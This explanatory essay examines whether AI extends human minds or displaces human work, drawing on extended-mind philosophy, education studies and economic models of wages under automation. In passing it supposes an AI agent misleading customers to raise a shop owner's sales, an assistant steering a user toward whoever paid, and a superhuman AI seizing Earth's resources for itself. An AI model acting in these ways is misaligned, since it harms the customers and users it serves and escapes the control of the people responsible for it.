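Noller's account works well for translating a letter, where the user can see the whole task. It works less well when a person gives only the initial instruction. If a shop owner tells an agent to raise sales and it starts misleading customers, it is pursuing her goal in a way she did not want, so its conduct does not extend her agency. Noller can call this a failure to integrate AI properly into human life. But then AI extends human agency only when it is properly integrated, and the theory offers no way to predict how often that will happen.

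### Licklider's partnership and Engelbart's architect

Engineers had proposed close partnerships with computers decades before philosophers debated whether tools could be part of the mind. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) modeled this partnership on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larva feeds inside the tree. He distinguished this from "mechanically extended man", in which the machine merely helps the person, and from systems in which people do whatever engineers have failed to automate and "are there more to help than to be helped".

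In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider recorded how he spent the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. For instance, to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, he spent several hours converting figures because no two experimenters had used the same measure of noise. He then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He admitted that he often chose problems based on whether the clerical work was feasible rather than on what he was intellectually able to do.

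This was one man's informal record of his own work, but if a computer had done that 85 percent instantly, he could have done nearly seven times as much of the rest in the same hours. The computer would have been a strong complement, in the economic sense, to his judgment. Since his judgment would then have been the only thing slowing the work, there would also have been a strong incentive to automate it.

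Licklider expected people to form hypotheses, judge results, deal with rare situations and, "at least in the early years", set the goals. Computers would test models, run simulations and plot graphs, and would have a "clearly secondary" role in diagnosis and recognising patterns. He was too cautious about that role, since software now reads X-rays.

Licklider also conceded that machines alone might eventually dominate thinking. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking by themselves before 1980, which left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it. "The 15 may be 10 or 500," he wrote, but those years should be intellectually the most creative in history. He compared the partnership to that of a fig tree and its insect, which go on needing each other, but he expected that computers might stop needing people, so citing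 him in support of a lasting partnership leaves out part of his view.

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) describes an architect who works at a computer screen three feet across and calls the computer his "clerk". He cuts a site into a hillside, tries out walls, and follows the building's future occupants through their day to see how the doors swing. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect has to decide what to do about it.

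Engelbart saw the computer as only one part of what extends a person's abilities. He listed physical objects, language, working methods, and training, and wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person using them. He argued that people solve large problems in small steps, and that these aids break a problem into steps small enough to take. An AI agent that delivers a finished building design takes those steps for the architect, who may never learn why a window is where it is. Engelbart's definition of augmentation includes both faster solutions and better comprehension, so it gives no basis for choosing between them when they conflict.

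Noller criticises Engelbart for paying too much attention to increasing effectiveness and too little to how technology changes a person's will or emotions. The criticism is partly fair, though Engelbart described augmentation as "a way of life" rather than a set of clever tricks. Engelbart proposed starting with computer programming and using each gain to help achieve the next. Programming is now among the kinds of work that AI agents can do with the least human help.

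### Whether using a tool makes it part of the mind

The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a causal link to the mind does not by itself make a tool part of the mind. A violinist cannot play without her violin, but the violin is not part of her arm. Clark and Chalmers can reply that they never treated a causal link as enough. They would not count a guidebook that Otto consulted once, but they count his notebook because it guides his actions as memory guides Inga's.

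Critics also argue that ink on paper has meaning only because people read it, whereas thoughts have meaning by themselves. Defenders reply that a single brain cell doesn't mean anything by itself either. On their view, the whole system has beliefs, and the notebook needs only to be a working part of it.

Supporters of "embedded" cognition take a more modest position between the two. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, they deny that parts of a person's surroundings are literally parts of her mind. They can still accept that she thinks badly without them. The difference hardly matters for Otto, since anyone who takes his notebook does him serious harm either way. It matters more for the extension view, because if AI is only part of our surroundings, it can be a rival as easily as anything else there. But successfully answering Adams and Aizawa's objections would not rule out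 rivalry either, because even a part of the body can work against the rest, as in an autoimmune disease.

### When a company owns the tool

Otto owns his notebook, and nobody profits from what he writes in it. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* argues that big technology companies already act as if they accepted the idea of the extended mind, because they turn people's memories, habits and communications into data they use to make a profit and influence behaviour.

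Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, takes such criticism seriously. He discusses Haraldsen's idea of "economic agency", which holds that writing and memory techniques mostly served their users' goals, while many digital systems pursue corporate goals that can conflict with the user's. He also discusses Slaby's "mind invasion", in which technology shapes people's feelings and habits from outside, often against their earlier inclinations. Noller now calls AI a "semi-agentive technology". The criticism complicates his claim that AI gets its purposes from people, because those people may be its owners rather than its users. For example, an assistant that recommends a hotel because the hotel paid for it extends the agency of someone other than the traveller.

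Clark and Chalmers have a partial reply. A surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, but her memories are still hers despite that possibility. Likewise, a company's power to change a chatbot does not show that the chatbot is outside the user's mind. But surgeons rarely alter people's memories, while companies change their models routinely. An assistant that a user has relied on for a year can start answering differently overnight, or the company can withdraw it.

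If an AI tool is part of its user's mind, the user has a stronger claim to protection from the company that controls it. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. The extended mind thesis could therefore support strong user rights over AI assistants, such as a right to be told before they change. A company that tells customers its product is part of their minds would find it hard to justify keeping the right to alter it whenever it likes.

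### Whether reliance weakens the person

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing mental work to a tool, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorizing it. Worries about it go back at least to Socrates, and generative AI has made them much stronger, according to New Scientist.

Some of the evidence from education supports the worry. Sarkar (2025) cites a study by Kreijkes and colleagues in which secondary school pupils retained and understood less when they used only a language model. Yan, Fang and Zou (2026), in *The association between generative AI use and university students' critical thinking*, describe a randomised study in which university students helped by ChatGPT wrote essays about as good as those of students helped by a human expert. But the ChatGPT group did much less to plan and monitor their own thinking, which the study called "metacognitive laziness",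 and a teacher who saw only the essays would have missed this difference.

Yan and colleagues' own results look more favourable to AI. They surveyed 421 Chinese undergraduates and found that those who used generative AI more also rated their critical thinking higher, by about a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of use. "Feedback literacy", the ability to understand, judge and act on feedback, in this case from AI, statistically accounted for about 72 percent of this association. However, the students rated themselves and answered every question at the same time. Confident students may use AI more, and people who get fluent answers all day may overrate their own reasoning. The experiment is better evidence of AI's effects, though it measured something narrower.

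Defenders of the extended mind can accept that people do worse when they lose the tool. Clark and Chalmers predicted that if we remove the external part of the system, its performance will drop, "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". On this view, testing people without the tool is like testing someone's memory after removing half of it. A student who writes badly without AI has therefore not necessarily become a worse thinker, and neither has an accountant who can no longer do long division by hand.

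This is a good reply for skills that people no longer need, but they still need to be able to check the tool while they use it. An accountant who has forgotten long division can still notice that a total is ten times too large, but a student who has never learned to build an argument may not notice that the chatbot's argument is bad. In Yan and colleagues' survey, feedback literacy had its strongest link with critical thinking among reflective students, who tend to question what they read. Those students may gain the most from AI, but they do not give it the automatic trust that Otto has in his notebook.

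## The case that AI will keep complementing human work

Someone who doubts that AI can become part of the human mind may still expect it to make human work more valuable. Economists argue that automating some tasks raises demand for others, and that people will keep doing the steps that a whole job's success depends on. The most ambitious argument is that people could keep well-paid work even if AI were better than them at every task, because AI's time would be too valuable to spend on everything.

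### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The task model, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) developed in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, treats production as a set of tasks that either people or machines can do. Machines rarely take over a whole occupation at once. For example, software may do an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping and leave her the unusual cases and client calls.

In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans explains how automation both lowers and raises demand for human work. Machines take over tasks that people used to be paid for (the displacement effect). But production becomes cheaper, so customers may buy more, and innovation creates new tasks in which people have the advantage (the reinstatement effect).

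Suppose an economy produces $100 worth of goods through ten tasks, each with an equal share of spending, and people do eight of them. Wages total $80. AI then takes over two of the eight, so people's share of income falls to 60 percent. Workers as a group gain if output rises to $150, since wages then total $90, but they lose if it rises only to $120, since wages then total $72. Now suppose one new task, which only people can do, replaces one of the automated ones. People's share is then 70 percent, so wages total $84 even if output is only $120.

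In this model, a mediocre machine can be worse for workers than a highly productive one. For example, a self-checkout till that is barely cheaper than a cashier takes over her task but adds almost nothing to output.

The Jevons paradox would have to be strong to keep everyone in a single occupation busy. If AI cuts the human work on a translated contract from ten hours to four, translators keep all their hours only if clients order two and a half times as many translations. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. That would fill the same working day only if customers bought ten times as much or paid for much more careful work. Gans points out that fewer people might end up doing the job.

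Workers as a whole can gain even when an industry shrinks. The labour economist David Autor (2024) notes in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that agriculture employed about 35 percent of American workers in 1900 and about 1 percent in 2022. People spent their money on other things instead of buying much more food, and most of today's jobs are specialities that did not exist until inventions or rising incomes created a need for them.

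This history is encouraging, but Autor admits that no economic law makes new work keep pace with automation, and he says recent evidence suggests automation has been ahead. The people who lose their jobs to automation often don't get the new work. Factories eliminated the jobs of Britain's handloom weavers fairly quickly after 1815, and working-class living standards took five decades to begin rising.

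The larger doubt is whether people will keep their advantage in new tasks. Each earlier kind of machine left people with work that it could not learn to do. A loom, for example, could not learn to repair looms. But a sufficiently general AI might learn a new task as quickly as people do. People probably have a head start where nobody has yet decided what good work looks like, since AI is weaker at tasks that call for judgment. Whether that head start can support a career depends on whether it lasts closer to six months or 20 years.

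### When every step has to go right

In many jobs one bad step spoils the others, but simple versions of the task model treat tasks as separate. A well-translated contract may be worthless if one figure is wrong. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this in 1993 by multiplying the qualities of the steps. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* recounts that he named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

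If a translation takes five steps and the translator gets each one right 90 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds only 59 percent of the time. If AI takes over four of the steps and gets each right 99 percent of the time, the success rate rises to 86 percent, even though she does the fifth no better than before. Improving her accuracy on that step from 90 to 95 percent would then add 4.8 percentage points to the success rate of the whole job, compared with 3.3 without AI. Autor likewise concluded, in a 2015 article quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

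Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker's time is fixed, so when a machine takes over one step, she can spend longer on the others and do them better. They call this the "focus" mechanism. If the translator now gets her one remaining step right 98 percent of the time, the whole job succeeds 94 percent of the time.

Because of this, automating a step can improve the result even if the machine does that step worse than the person did. Imagine a job with two steps, where the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it, and the quality of the result is the two multiplied together. If she spends half the day on each, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one step at a quality of 0.4, she can spend the whole day on the other, and the result is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

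Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise while AI takes over parts of their jobs. They also conclude that common measures of "exposure" to AI, which add up the tasks it could do, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another.

In their model, automation happens in jumps, because automating one task changes the gain from automating others. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result by considering the order of tasks. The gain from automating a step is larger if AI can also do the steps next to it. A worker who has to check the AI's output after every step may lose the time she saved, but if the AI does three steps in a row, she only has to check once. A job might therefore change little for years while AI improves and then change a great deal at once, so a few years of little change are weak evidence that the job is safe.

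The protection lasts only while some step still needs a person. The economist Jakub Growiec argues that automating part of a complex task raises demand for human work on the rest, but automating the whole task lowers demand for human work. If AI learned the translator's last step and got it right 99 percent of the time, the job would succeed 95 percent of the time without her, slightly more often than with her full attention. As with Licklider's judgment, the last human step is also the one most worth automating. Models of full automation are much less favourable to workers.

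### Extending expertise to more people

Even a task that only people can do may pay badly if almost anyone can do it. Autor compares air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both make quick decisions that prevent deadly collisions, but in 2022 the median American controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380. Controllers need years of training, so few people can replace them.

Gans describes a framework, developed by Autor and Neil Thompson, for predicting how automation changes pay. If software takes over a clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it, so wages can rise while employment falls. If technology takes over the most demanding part of a job, more people qualify, so employment can rise while wages fall.

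Autor hopes that AI can let more people do expert work without making that work unskilled. Earlier computers followed explicit rules. They replaced many clerks, whose work consisted of following rules, and made doctors and lawyers more productive by giving them information faster. AI learns from examples and can pick up judgment that nobody has managed to write down. He argues that workers with less training could use its guidance to make some of the decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite professionals.

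His precedent is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary in 2022 was $125,900. Electronic medical records helped them make good decisions, but the occupation exists because nurses and doctors set up training and certification and got the law changed over the opposition of the American Medical Association. AI could provide better guidance than medical records do, but somebody would still have to overcome that kind of opposition in each profession.

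Workers would also still need training. Autor imagines following a YouTube video to replace the fuse box in his 19th-century house, and finding partway through that his fuse box differs slightly from the one shown. An electrician could use the video safely, but Autor would risk a shock or a fire.

Autor describes all this as "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable". But expertise pays well because it is scarce, and AI would make it less scarce. Nurses may gain and patients may pay less, but doctors could lose. If AI eventually lets people diagnose themselves, nurses could lose too, much as London's cab drivers spent years memorising the city's streets before navigation apps made that knowledge unnecessary. *Why I'm worried about job loss* objects that many forecasts assume most workers have the tacit, strategic knowledge that complements AI. Autor was also writing in early 2024,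 when he expected AI mainly to advise and alert decision-makers, but employers can now also buy agents that do some of the work themselves.

### The customer support study

Some of the best evidence for Autor's claim comes from customer support. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support workers at a software company that was introducing an AI assistant. The assistant, trained on millions of transcripts of service requests, suggested replies during customer chats, and the workers decided whether to use them. The company introduced it in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who already had it with those who did not.

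Workers with the assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour on average, and novice and low-skilled workers resolved 34 percent more, according to a summary by Legge (2025) for Stanford's business school. The most experienced and skilled workers gained little. Autor reports that new workers reached the level of experienced ones in three months instead of ten. They were also less likely to quit, probably because customers were less hostile to them.

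The assistant seems to have passed on what the best workers knew, which is what Autor hopes for. The evidence is also more realistic than evidence from most laboratory experiments, because the people studied were doing their ordinary jobs.

The study measured productivity, however, and a more productive worker may still lose her job. A gain of 14 percent lets the company handle the same number of customer problems with about 12 percent fewer hours of work, and customers are unlikely to have more trouble with their software just because help is cheap. Experienced workers' skill may also be worth less once newcomers can draw on it. And a company could use the same transcripts to train a system that answers customers by itself. Brynjolfsson has called this temptation to replace people the "Turing Trap".

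Other experiments are less consistent about who gains. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found in their review *AI and jobs* that novices tend to gain most on simple tasks, but that the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. Some of the gains on simple tasks may come from "passive pasting", where workers hand in the AI's output unchanged. Workers who do this add little, so their employers have little reason to keep paying them.

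### When AI is better at everything

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have good jobs because of comparative advantage. He borrows a textbook example in which a venture capitalist types faster than his secretary but hires the secretary anyway, because every hour he spent typing would be an hour not spent making deals. The secretary gives up less by typing, and so has the comparative advantage in it.

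AI's time is limited, like the venture capitalist's, because AI runs on computing power, or "compute", and the world has only so much of it at any moment. Suppose some amount of compute could produce $1,000 of value by doing an hour's medical appointment, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to get $1,000, so the human should see the patient even though the AI is five times better at it.

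This logic also sets a limit on wages. An employer will not pay a person more for a piece of work than it would cost to have AI do it, so

highest possible wage = (human output per hour ÷ AI output per hour) × cost of an AI hour

where the cost of an AI hour includes whatever the AI could have earned in its best other use. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar limit in a model of an economy where AI can do all work: the compute needed to replace a person's work caps her wage.

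Suppose a person produces 40 units an hour and an AI produces 100. If the AI costs $5 an hour, it makes each unit for 5 cents, so the person can earn at most $2 an hour. If the AI costs $1,000 an hour, each unit costs $10, and she can earn up to $400 an hour. Her skill and the AI's are the same in both cases. Her wage may be well below $400, since customers may not want the product at $10 a unit and other people may do the work for less.

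Comparative advantage protects wages only while AI time stays scarce. If AI became twice as good at every task but no more plentiful, an hour of AI time would be worth roughly twice as much, and the limit on a human worker's wage would hardly change. That limit falls when AI time becomes plentiful and cheap.

Many of Smith's readers told him that compute would become very cheap. He replied that no amount of abundance can make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for AI, which keeps AI's time valuable. He is right that people would always have a comparative advantage in something, but that doesn't guarantee high wages. As companies get more AI hours, they run out of uses worth $1,000 and turn to uses worth $10. If they can keep adding data centres, competition will also push the price of an AI hour towards the cost of supplying it. That cost will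 never be zero, but in the example a cost of $5 was enough to bring the highest possible wage down to $2.

Smith thinks compute might stay scarce because it is hard to make. He cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But newer factories make far more powerful chips, and the cost of a given amount of computing has fallen enormously over the decades.

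### Wages, horses and land

Matthew Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace people in every kind of work. Comparative advantage means that both sides gain from trade, but it does not determine how much. There may always be some job for everyone who will accept a low enough wage, but that wage may be too low to live on.

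Barnett also explains why wages might not recover. When all workers are human, wages cannot stay below what people need to survive, because workers would die, labour would become scarcer, and wages would rise again. AI workers would remove that floor, since they need only energy and hardware and could keep working for wages too low to keep a person alive.

He guesses that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He thinks wages could rise for many years first, because AI would speed up innovation and make human work more productive. His objection to the argument from comparative advantage does not depend on these odds.

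In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation would probably make most people vastly better off even as wages collapsed, because people have other sources of income, such as investments. People without investments would depend on what governments or AI's owners chose to give them. The three founded a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in presenting this as good news.

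The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone goes on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many no longer earned enough to pay for their hay, and their owners sent them to the glue factory. Suppose a person earns $20 a day, and the land and energy that keep her alive could earn $50 a day running AI. Her work still has some value, but whoever controls the land would make more by taking it away from her. Yudkowsky fears that a superhuman AI acting for itself would take all of the Earth's sunlight for the same reason. The AI would need goals of its own to do this, but human owners of data centres could also take land and energy away from people.

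Smith had raised the example of horses himself. He wrote that compute limits only AI, but people also need energy, and AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food. He pointed to farming businesses that use most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short. He expected governments to limit the resources AI can use or tax its owners, though he thought this might be unnecessary if compute stayed hard to make.

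When Smith reposted the essay two years later, he complained that most readers thought he had promised good jobs, when he had only said they were possible. He now described the essay as a case for some limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy people need.

Such a limit would leave people land and energy, and it would keep AI hours scarce, which would raise the highest wage people could earn. But it would also reduce what AI could produce, including medical care, and a country that acted alone might lose business to others. A government willing to limit AI for people's sake could instead tax it and give people the money, which would protect their incomes but not their jobs. In either case, people's living standards would depend mainly on political decisions, and comparative advantage would only help determine which work they did.

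Even if AI stayed scarce, the kinds of work where people had the advantage could change quickly. Smith imagines AI taking over doctors' work, then becoming so valuable elsewhere a decade later that hospitals want human doctors again, after many medical schools have closed.

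## The case that AI will displace human work

People would always have a comparative advantage in some kind of work, so economists who expect displacement mostly ask what the remaining work would pay. The pay depends on how easily AI can take a person's place, and on what else is scarce, such as buildings, land or computing power.

### When more AI lowers wages

In Steele and Cruz's imaginary office, better software made an extra analyst hour more productive even when the software could easily do the analysts' part. That result depends on the office having only two inputs. Most production also needs ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles:

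Y = K^a × L^(1 − a), where L = (AI^r + H^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, K is ordinary capital, and a is the share of income that goes to its owners. L is all the work that AI and people do, and H is the number of human hours in L. Like ρ in the office example, r determines how easily AI can replace people.

Economists usually express r as the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − r). It measures how much employers change their mix of AI and people when relative prices change. If the elasticity is 2 and AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, employers use about 2 percent more AI for each human hour. If r is 1, the elasticity is infinite, and employers use whichever is cheaper.

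In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more human hour adds to output:

wage = (1 − a) × K^a × L^(1 − a − r) × H^(r − 1)

Adding AI raises L. If K and H stay the same, the wage rises only if the exponent 1 − a − r is positive, so r must be below 1 − a, or equivalently, the elasticity must be below 1/a. Having more AI to work with makes people more productive, but they also have to share the same buildings and vehicles with it. The more easily AI can replace people, the smaller the productivity gain.

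Suppose a is one-third, so the threshold elasticity is 3, and AI rises from 1 unit to 8 while K and H stay at 1.

| | r = 0.5 (elasticity 2) | r = 0.67 (elasticity 3) | r = 1 (infinite elasticity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Up 138% | Up 150% | Up 173% |
| Human wage | Up 24% | No change | Down 39% |
| Human part of the income going to L | From 50% to 26% | From 50% to 20% | From 50% to 11% |

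The labour share, the part of total income paid for human work, falls in all three cases, including the one where wages rise. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence that workers are getting poorer.

The 39 percent fall also depends on K staying fixed. If ordinary capital doubled, the wage would fall by only 24 percent, and if it grew 4.5-fold, as L does in that case, the wage would return to where it started. AI would make buildings and vehicles more profitable, so companies would have good reason to build more of them. But construction takes time, and the supply of land is fixed.

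Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, uses these equations to model an ageing economy and sets the elasticity at 2, so more AI raises wages. Yango considers an elasticity above the threshold empirically implausible because existing estimates run from about 0.4 to 1.3. However, those estimates are for labour and capital in general, and Yango acknowledges that direct estimates for labour and AI are scarce. Unlike a forklift, AI can learn new tasks, which may make it easier to substitute for people. Even a good estimate today could therefore be a poor guide to the elasticity in ten years.

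### If machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, consider many tasks, ranging from adding numbers, which takes very little computing, to walking over uneven ground, which takes a lot. As computers improve, machines can do more demanding tasks, but people are still needed for the ones machines can't yet do. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of any one limits what the others can produce.

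Some who predict displacement answer the argument that innovation creates new work for people by breaking work into very small tasks. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, has a new job, but its tasks are deciding what she wants, writing, and reading and judging the result, all of which people did before. On this view, new occupations are new combinations of old tasks, so machines that can do those tasks can do the new jobs too.

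In one economic model, automation first raises wages and later lowers them. At first, people leave the automated tasks to machines and concentrate on the others, where human work is scarce. Eventually so few human-only tasks remain that people crowd into them and their work stops being scarce. Some people then go back to tasks that machines can do, where they earn only what it would cost to use a machine instead.

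In one modelled example, the economy has ten units of capital for every unit of labour, and the tasks are strong complements. Wages climb to almost seven times their starting level when machines do a little over 80 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent, and when machines do 91 percent of tasks, people earn what they would have earned with no machines at all.

This is a serious problem for the hope that people will prosper by doing the last few steps of each job. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker can gain when a machine takes over her other steps, because she can concentrate on the one that is left. But across a whole economy, everyone who has lost a task competes for the ones that remain. Strong complementarity between tasks doesn't prevent this, because the point at which human work stops being scarce depends on how many tasks machines can do and how much capital there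 is per worker, not on how strongly the tasks complement one another.

More capital delays that point, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and saving. They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining human-only tasks each year, without ever finishing | Rise by about 2 percent a year |
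| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but some always need people | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The 5 and 20 years are assumptions based on a 2023 guess by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In the model, wages collapse if machines can eventually do every task, however much people save. With the parameters Korinek and Suh chose, wages fall about 64 percent below their level at the start of the simulation. Output then grows by 18 percent a year while wages stay flat, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

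If some tasks always need people, wages depend on how quickly machines take over the others. The same parameters imply that wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18 percent a year, capital cannot accumulate fast enough to keep up, and wages collapse even though some tasks still need people. Korinek and Suh chose the parameters for illustration, so the exact percentages matter little. But the overall pattern means that someone could correctly predict that AI will never do everything and still be wrong about wages.

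Scarce resources make the outlook for wages worse. If production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and its owners receive 10 percent of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. But if machines do much of the research, technology may advance so quickly that wages start rising again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely but do not combine them in one model, so they leave open which would be stronger.

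### Work that the economy can grow without

Restrepo looks further ahead, to an economy where computers can do every kind of work and computing power grows without limit. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, or without its price soaring. Producing energy, delivering goods and doing science are probably bottlenecks. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed. Crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics might be supplementary.

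In his model, computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose people made all the deliveries while computers ran the factories. Factory output would keep growing but deliveries would not, so goods would pile up until it became worthwhile to use computers for deliveries too. People could go on delivering alongside the machines, but comparative advantage could not reserve the work for them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, because computing power is more useful elsewhere.

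As in the argument from comparative advantage, a person's wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace her. A courier who works alongside the machines earns exactly that amount. A potter whose craft is still entirely human earns less, since otherwise a computer would already be making the pots. Supplementary work can therefore offer people stable jobs, but Restrepo does not expect its pay to rise.

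The labour share tends to zero because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that the economy's computers could perform about 10^21 in 2023. By that rough measure, computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold, or about 16 doublings, to match the brains of 8 billion people. That would take about 33 years if it doubled every two years, as in Moore's law. If it doubled every six months, the pace Korinek and Suh give for the computing used in leading AI systems, it would take about eight years, though the world's whole stock of computers is unlikely to grow that fast. A computer might also need much less computing power than a brain to do the same job, in which case the labour share would fall sooner.

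Despite all this, Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. A few of them could move to a zone without AGI and produce things the old way. If they could earn more there, they would already have moved in a competitive economy, so total wages cannot fall below their old level.

The argument works only if nothing besides computing power and human skill is scarce. A zone without AGI also needs fields and electricity, and data centres might outbid it for both. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and land, and that wages and land income combined would still rise. But a worker who rents her home wouldn't benefit from the rise in land income, and could be worse off because of it.

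Restrepo's conclusion seems to contradict the collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two use different baselines. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy where computers do no work. Korinek and Suh start with machines already doing about 61 percent of tasks, which has made human work scarce and well paid, and full automation takes that gain away. A worker deciding whether to worry should probably compare her future wage with what she earns now, so Korinek and Suh's comparison is more relevant to her.

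Wages could still keep growing after AGI. Restrepo also considers an economy where computers do science, and his equations imply that the computing power a worker saves becomes more valuable as technology improves. Wages then grow without limit, but more slowly than output, so labour's share of income tends to zero even in this favourable case.

The path to such an economy could be smooth or abrupt. If computing power is the main constraint, machines spread gradually and people have time to change jobs. If computing power is plentiful and only the know-how is missing, a breakthrough can immediately cut the pay of a whole occupation. Restrepo expects the abrupt path to produce large temporary gains for people whose skills computers cannot yet copy, and they may take their rising pay as a sign that they are safe.

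### The comparison with horses

The replacement of horses by cars fits Korinek and Suh's account quite well. A horse can do only a limited range of work, and engines eventually did all of it more cheaply. Railways had earlier increased the demand for horses, which carried goods to and from stations. Horses thus complemented one kind of engine before another kind replaced them, so a period of rising wages does not prove that AI won't eventually replace human workers.

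People can learn far more kinds of work than horses can, which helps explain why earlier machines did not replace people. But the human brain has limited capacity, which Korinek and Suh treat as a reason to take full automation seriously. The more convincing critics of the comparison with horses accept that machines may be able to do people's jobs, but point to things that people have and horses did not.

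Unlike horses, many people own homes, shares or pensions, and capital earns more as it takes over human work. Korinek and Suh's parameters imply that the annual return on capital, after depreciation, rises from about 6 percent to 40 percent when wages collapse. A worker on $50,000 a year whose wage fell by 64 percent would break even if she had about $95,000 invested. The 40 percent comes from a very simple model and is not a forecast, but the calculation shows that automation could make one worker richer and ruin her colleague, depending on their savings. The model leaves out this problem because it has a single representative household that owns everything.

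People can also vote to tax the owners of AI. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource like land and sharing the returns. Voters could instead choose to slow automation. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, a government that began slowing automation around year 14 could keep wages growing exponentially, but the country would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had. Either policy requires voters to keep their influence once the economy no longer needs their work, and some researchers doubt that they would.

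A preference for human service would protect people's jobs as well as their incomes. Audiences still follow human chess players even though computers play better. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for roles that society may want to keep human, such as priest, judge and lawmaker. They find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even if full automation were technically possible.

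Wages can rise even if human service is only a small part of the economy. Suppose total income is $100 and workers receive $60 of it. AI then raises total income to $1,000 and takes over everything except human service, on which people spend 10 percent of their income. Workers now receive $100. Their share of income has fallen from 60 percent to 10 percent, but their wages have risen by two-thirds. As long as people kept spending the same fraction of their income on human service, wages would then grow as fast as the economy.

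Restrepo rules this out by assuming that enough computing power can make up for any lack of "human touch". He imagines an AI therapist that knows you perfectly, never gets tired and matches the best in the world, and asks whether you would still insist on a human one. He also asks whether anyone would deny a sick child a better diagnosis because it came from a machine. This is convincing for medicine, because patients mostly want to get well, but less so for a live concert or a wedding speech, where the performer is part of what the audience came for.

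Even a real preference for human workers may not last. Korinek and Suh point out that if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it could become hard to justify leaving trials to people. They add that a sufficiently good robot priest might be indistinguishable from a human one. The market for human work could also be small. People still keep horses for riding and racing, but this takes far fewer horses than farming and transport once did.

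### When workers can no longer afford to buy

Unlike horses, workers are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry in which each company decides how many workers to replace with AI, and laid-off workers have less to spend on what the companies sell.

Suppose seven companies each pay $100 a day for a worker, and AI can do the same work for $30. A laid-off worker makes up 30 percent of her lost income elsewhere, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each layoff then saves the company $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales. But the lost sales are spread over all seven companies, so the company that laid off the worker loses only $5.

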